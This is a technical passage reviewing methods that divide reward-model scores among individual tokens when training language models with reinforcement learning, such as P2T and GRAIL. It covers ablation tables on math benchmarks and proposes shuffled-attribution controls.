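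The response's total reward must stay fixed when it is divided among words, or the preference between two responses can reverse. If prompt words received part of the weight, the response would lose that part of its reward. Suppose two responses score 2 and 1, and the first keeps 40% of its reward while the second keeps 90%. Their totals become 0.8 and 0.9, which reverses the preference. Chan and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the weights over the response alone.

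A wrong split can still harm training, even though it doesn't change the optimum. PPO credits each token only with the rewards that come at that token or later. If the second of two tokens determines the score but the split assigns the whole score to the first, the reward after choosing the second token is always zero, so the policy gets no signal about which one to choose. Ordinary potential shaping avoids this because the potential depends only on the state reached so far, whereas an attention weight or a Shapley value for an early token depends on how the response ends. In practice, part of the score is left at the last token, which gives every choice some signal.

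*RED* splits the reward in a way that is closer to real shaping. Each token's reward is the change in the reward model's score when that token is added to the preceding text, starting from the score of the prompt alone. Any prompt offset therefore cancels. However, the reward model has to score unfinished responses, which it was not trained on.

### What produced the gains

The largest gain comes from the method of Wu and colleagues, P2T, which divides a process reward model's score for each step among the step's tokens. In a step with score $\mathcal{R}_s$, it pays token $i$

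$$\mathcal{R}_s + \eta\, w_i\, \mathcal{R}_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

where $I_i$ is the estimated effect of replacing the token with padding, the sum runs over the tokens in the step, and $\eta$ is 0.5. Adding these rewards to GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME24, a set of competition problems, from 28.8% to 40.3%. Over seven benchmarks the average rose from 48.0% to 53.8%. Wu and colleagues also varied one part of the method at a time.

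| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer only | 48.0% |
| With step scores, equal for all tokens in a step | 50.6% |
| With P2T | 53.8% |
| With P2T, keeping the sign of the influence | 52.6% |
| With P2T, replacing tokens with the average embedding | 52.5% |
| With P2T, replacing tokens with a zero vector | 51.4% |
| With P2T, replacing tokens with the end-of-response token | 50.3% |

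Of the 5.8-point gain, 2.6 points come from having a process reward model at all, and 3.2 from dividing its scores among tokens.

P2T trains a slightly more accurate policy when it discards the sign of each token's influence. Suppose a correct step scores 1, and one token in it has an influence of 3 and another an influence of −1. P2T assigns them rewards of 1.375 and 1.125, so the token that lowered the score gets more than a token with no influence, which gets 1. The signed version assigns 1.375 and 0.875, which describes the reward model better but trains a slightly worse policy. Wu and colleagues suggest that an imbalance between positive and negative terms causes this. Their explanation is plausible, since the signed version also changes the total reward for a step, and it means the comparison doesn't show that the signs are wrong. But higher accuracy evidently doesn't identify the signal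 that is more faithful to the reward model.

The choice of replacement supports the same conclusion. An estimate based on the end-of-response token might perfectly predict how that replacement changes the score, and the policy would still gain nothing from it. Training success depends both on whether the attribution predicts the intervention's effect and on whether that effect is useful to know. These results do show that the particular weights matter, because uneven weights alone gave no improvement in the last row.

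Wu and colleagues do not compare their estimates with exact replacement. Li and colleagues come closest. They weight tokens in GRPO by how much each one affects the policy's final answer. One version replaces each token with padding and measures how much the answer's probabilities shift. The other adds noise to the embeddings and uses a gradient. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

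| Token weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 51.3% | 57.3% | 47.8% |
| Random | 51.1% | 56.8% | 47.8% |
| Policy's uncertainty | 52.5% | 57.9% | 48.9% |
| Gradient estimate | 53.2% | 59.2% | 49.2% |
| Exact replacement | 53.7% | 59.5% | 49.7% |

The gradient gives nearly the same accuracy as exact replacement, but two sets of weights can train equally good policies without agreeing about individual tokens. The random-weight control rules out the idea that any uneven weighting helps. However, a policy can still gain from token weights that don't measure influence on the answer. Weights based on the policy's uncertainty produce half of the gain on Qwen2.5-7B, and a method that only tracks which tokens tend to occur in correct solutions reached 59.0% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

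In *GRAIL*, Pala, Toh and Poria (2026) weight tokens by the gradient of the policy's loss on its own final answer, multiplied by the token's embedding. Average accuracy across five models rose by 3.60 points over GRPO. They don't use a reward model either, only a check of the answer. They also set some weights by hand instead of using the attributions. Tokens in the final answer tended to get low weights, so they raised those weights to the maximum, and they gave a neutral weight to the markers around the answer and to everything after it. These choices are sensible for training, but they make the weights a less accurate description of the gradients.

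Their other experiments show how much the gain depends on where they apply the weights.

| Solutions with weighted tokens | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 55.20% | 57.72% |
| Correct solutions only | 53.33% | 58.20% |
| All solutions | 58.15% | 58.79% |
| Wrong solutions only | 58.86% | 62.04% |

The same attribution formula makes Qwen3-4B worse when applied to correct solutions and better when applied to wrong ones. Pala and colleagues think the formula may be better at finding errors than at finding decisive correct steps. They also find that the weights peak at the beginning and end of a solution, and they ascribe this to how transformers pass information along rather than to the content there. When they tried Li and colleagues' gradient method, it scored higher than GRPO on Qwen3-4B (57.39%) but lower on Qwen3-8B (55.75%).

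A better experiment would shuffle each response's attributions among its tokens and train on both the shuffled and original versions. The shuffled weights would have the same sizes but be on the wrong tokens, so any remaining gain could not come from attributing the score to the right words. Shuffling only among neighbouring tokens would also preserve the peaks at the two ends. Neither control would show that the attributions predict score changes. Testing that requires exact replacement, which takes 25,050 forward passes for 50 responses of 500 tokens. By comparison, a P2T training run of 500 steps with a batch size of 256 processes at least 128,000 responses.
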